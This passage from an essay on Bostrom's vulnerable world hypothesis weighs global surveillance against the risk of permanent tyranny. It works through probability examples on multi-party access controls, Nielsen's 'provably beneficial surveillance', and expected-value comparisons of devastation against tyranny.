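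The difficulty is that a rule which makes abuse harder may also delay or block a legitimate search. Suppose that five bodies control access to the recordings. Each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of a would-be tyrant, and each has a 95 per cent chance of approving a justified request in time. If all five have to agree, the tyrant will control the system only if he controls them all, a chance of

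0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000.

But a justified request will succeed only

0.95^5 ≈ 77%

of the time. With the 8,200 attackers of the earlier example, about 1,900 would slip through. If any three of the five are enough, a justified request will succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time, and only nine or ten attackers will slip through. The tyrant's chance rises to about 0.9 per cent, however, and nine or ten attackers are still far too many if each could kill billions.

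Both results depend on the five bodies being independent. If the same government appoints them all, or the same emergency frightens them all, requiring five permissions may offer little more protection than requiring one.

Bostrom only sketches structured transparency, and he says the chance of achieving it in practice needs further study. In a note, he mentions that someone might subvert the project while building it, or its flaws might appear only after a period of normal use. Even a system that worked perfectly could lead other countries to copy the surveillance without the democratic safeguards.

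Nielsen proposes a more demanding goal, "provably beneficial surveillance". The system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science and technology. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere, since no proof can cover everything that happens in the real world.

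He is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency have, in his view, done surprisingly little harm to individuals, considering how much they know. Apple, for example, knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the average citizen. He doesn't offer these organizations as models, but he would like to understand why the abuses haven't been far worse. Part of the explanation may be that they operate alongside courts, newspapers and competitors. If so, their record is weak evidence of how a worldwide monopoly on surveillance would behave.

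Nielsen also argues that surveillance systems could be much better, because most have had little outside oversight or competition, and their designers have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He cites the messaging app Signal to show what is possible when the people in charge really try to put users first. But Signal protects its users partly by collecting very little data about them, and a system that has to detect a secret bomb-maker must collect a great deal.

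Nielsen says working out such a system would take extensive work beyond the scope of his notes. He is unsure that any benefit would outweigh the harms, and suspects there are other solutions. Provably beneficial surveillance is still a goal and structured transparency is an outline, so neither is yet a reason to think the risk of tyranny would be small.

### Devastation or tyranny?

Suppose that a surveillance system would cut the chance of civilizational devastation this century from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, but would add a 3 per cent chance of a lasting worldwide tyranny. The total chance of disaster falls from 10 per cent to 8. If the two disasters were equally bad, the system would be worth having. If D is the badness of devastation and T the badness of tyranny, it is worth having when

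5 × D > 3 × T,

that is, when tyranny is less than about 1.7 times as bad as devastation.

The comparison could go either way even if we count only people alive today. Devastation at Bostrom's threshold would kill about 1.23 billion people, so reducing its probability by 5 points would prevent about 62 million expected deaths. Tyranny would affect all 8.2 billion people, so raising its probability by 3 points would add about 246 million to the expected number living under it. The two balance if living under the tyranny is a quarter as bad as dying in the catastrophe, but some tyrannies would be much better or worse than that.

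The answer may change completely if future generations count. Survivors of devastation that only just met Bostrom's threshold might rebuild, but a tyranny that never ended could be an existential catastrophe. *Singleton*, a forum post about the risks and benefits of one world government, says that a single government would help with most large existential risks, but that a stable tyranny armed with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk.

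It is hard to know whether such a tyranny could be permanent. Past dictatorships have ended through foreign defeat, rebellion, economic failure or quarrels over succession. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and good surveillance would make rebellion very difficult. But it could still decay from within, as Hanson fears, and that decay might at least end the tyranny.

Let s be the chance that the tyranny would be permanent, and let r be the chance that devastation would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. Someone who cares only about existential catastrophe should then want the system if

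5 × r > 3 × s,

which means that r must be more than 60 per cent of s. If half of such tyrannies would be permanent, and one devastation in ten would lead to an existential catastrophe, the system prevents 0.5 points of existential risk and adds 1.5. It makes the long-term future more dangerous, although it makes disaster of some kind less likely.

If the most likely black ball is a pathogen that would kill everyone, however, r is close to 1, and the system is worth having even if every tyranny would be permanent. The case for surveillance is therefore stronger on Bostrom's x-VWH, which is about existential catastrophe, than on the ordinary version of the hypothesis. The ordinary version's lower threshold for catastrophe makes it easier to believe, but also a weaker reason to risk permanent tyranny.

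The balance also depends on how likely a black ball is, as Bostrom's remark about proportionality implies. If the danger is less likely, the system's benefit shrinks, but the risk of tyranny may not. If the chance of devastation were only 5 per cent, and the system halved it but added a 3 per cent chance of tyranny, the total chance of disaster would rise from 5 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Someone who believed those figures should reject the system even if tyranny were no worse than devastation.
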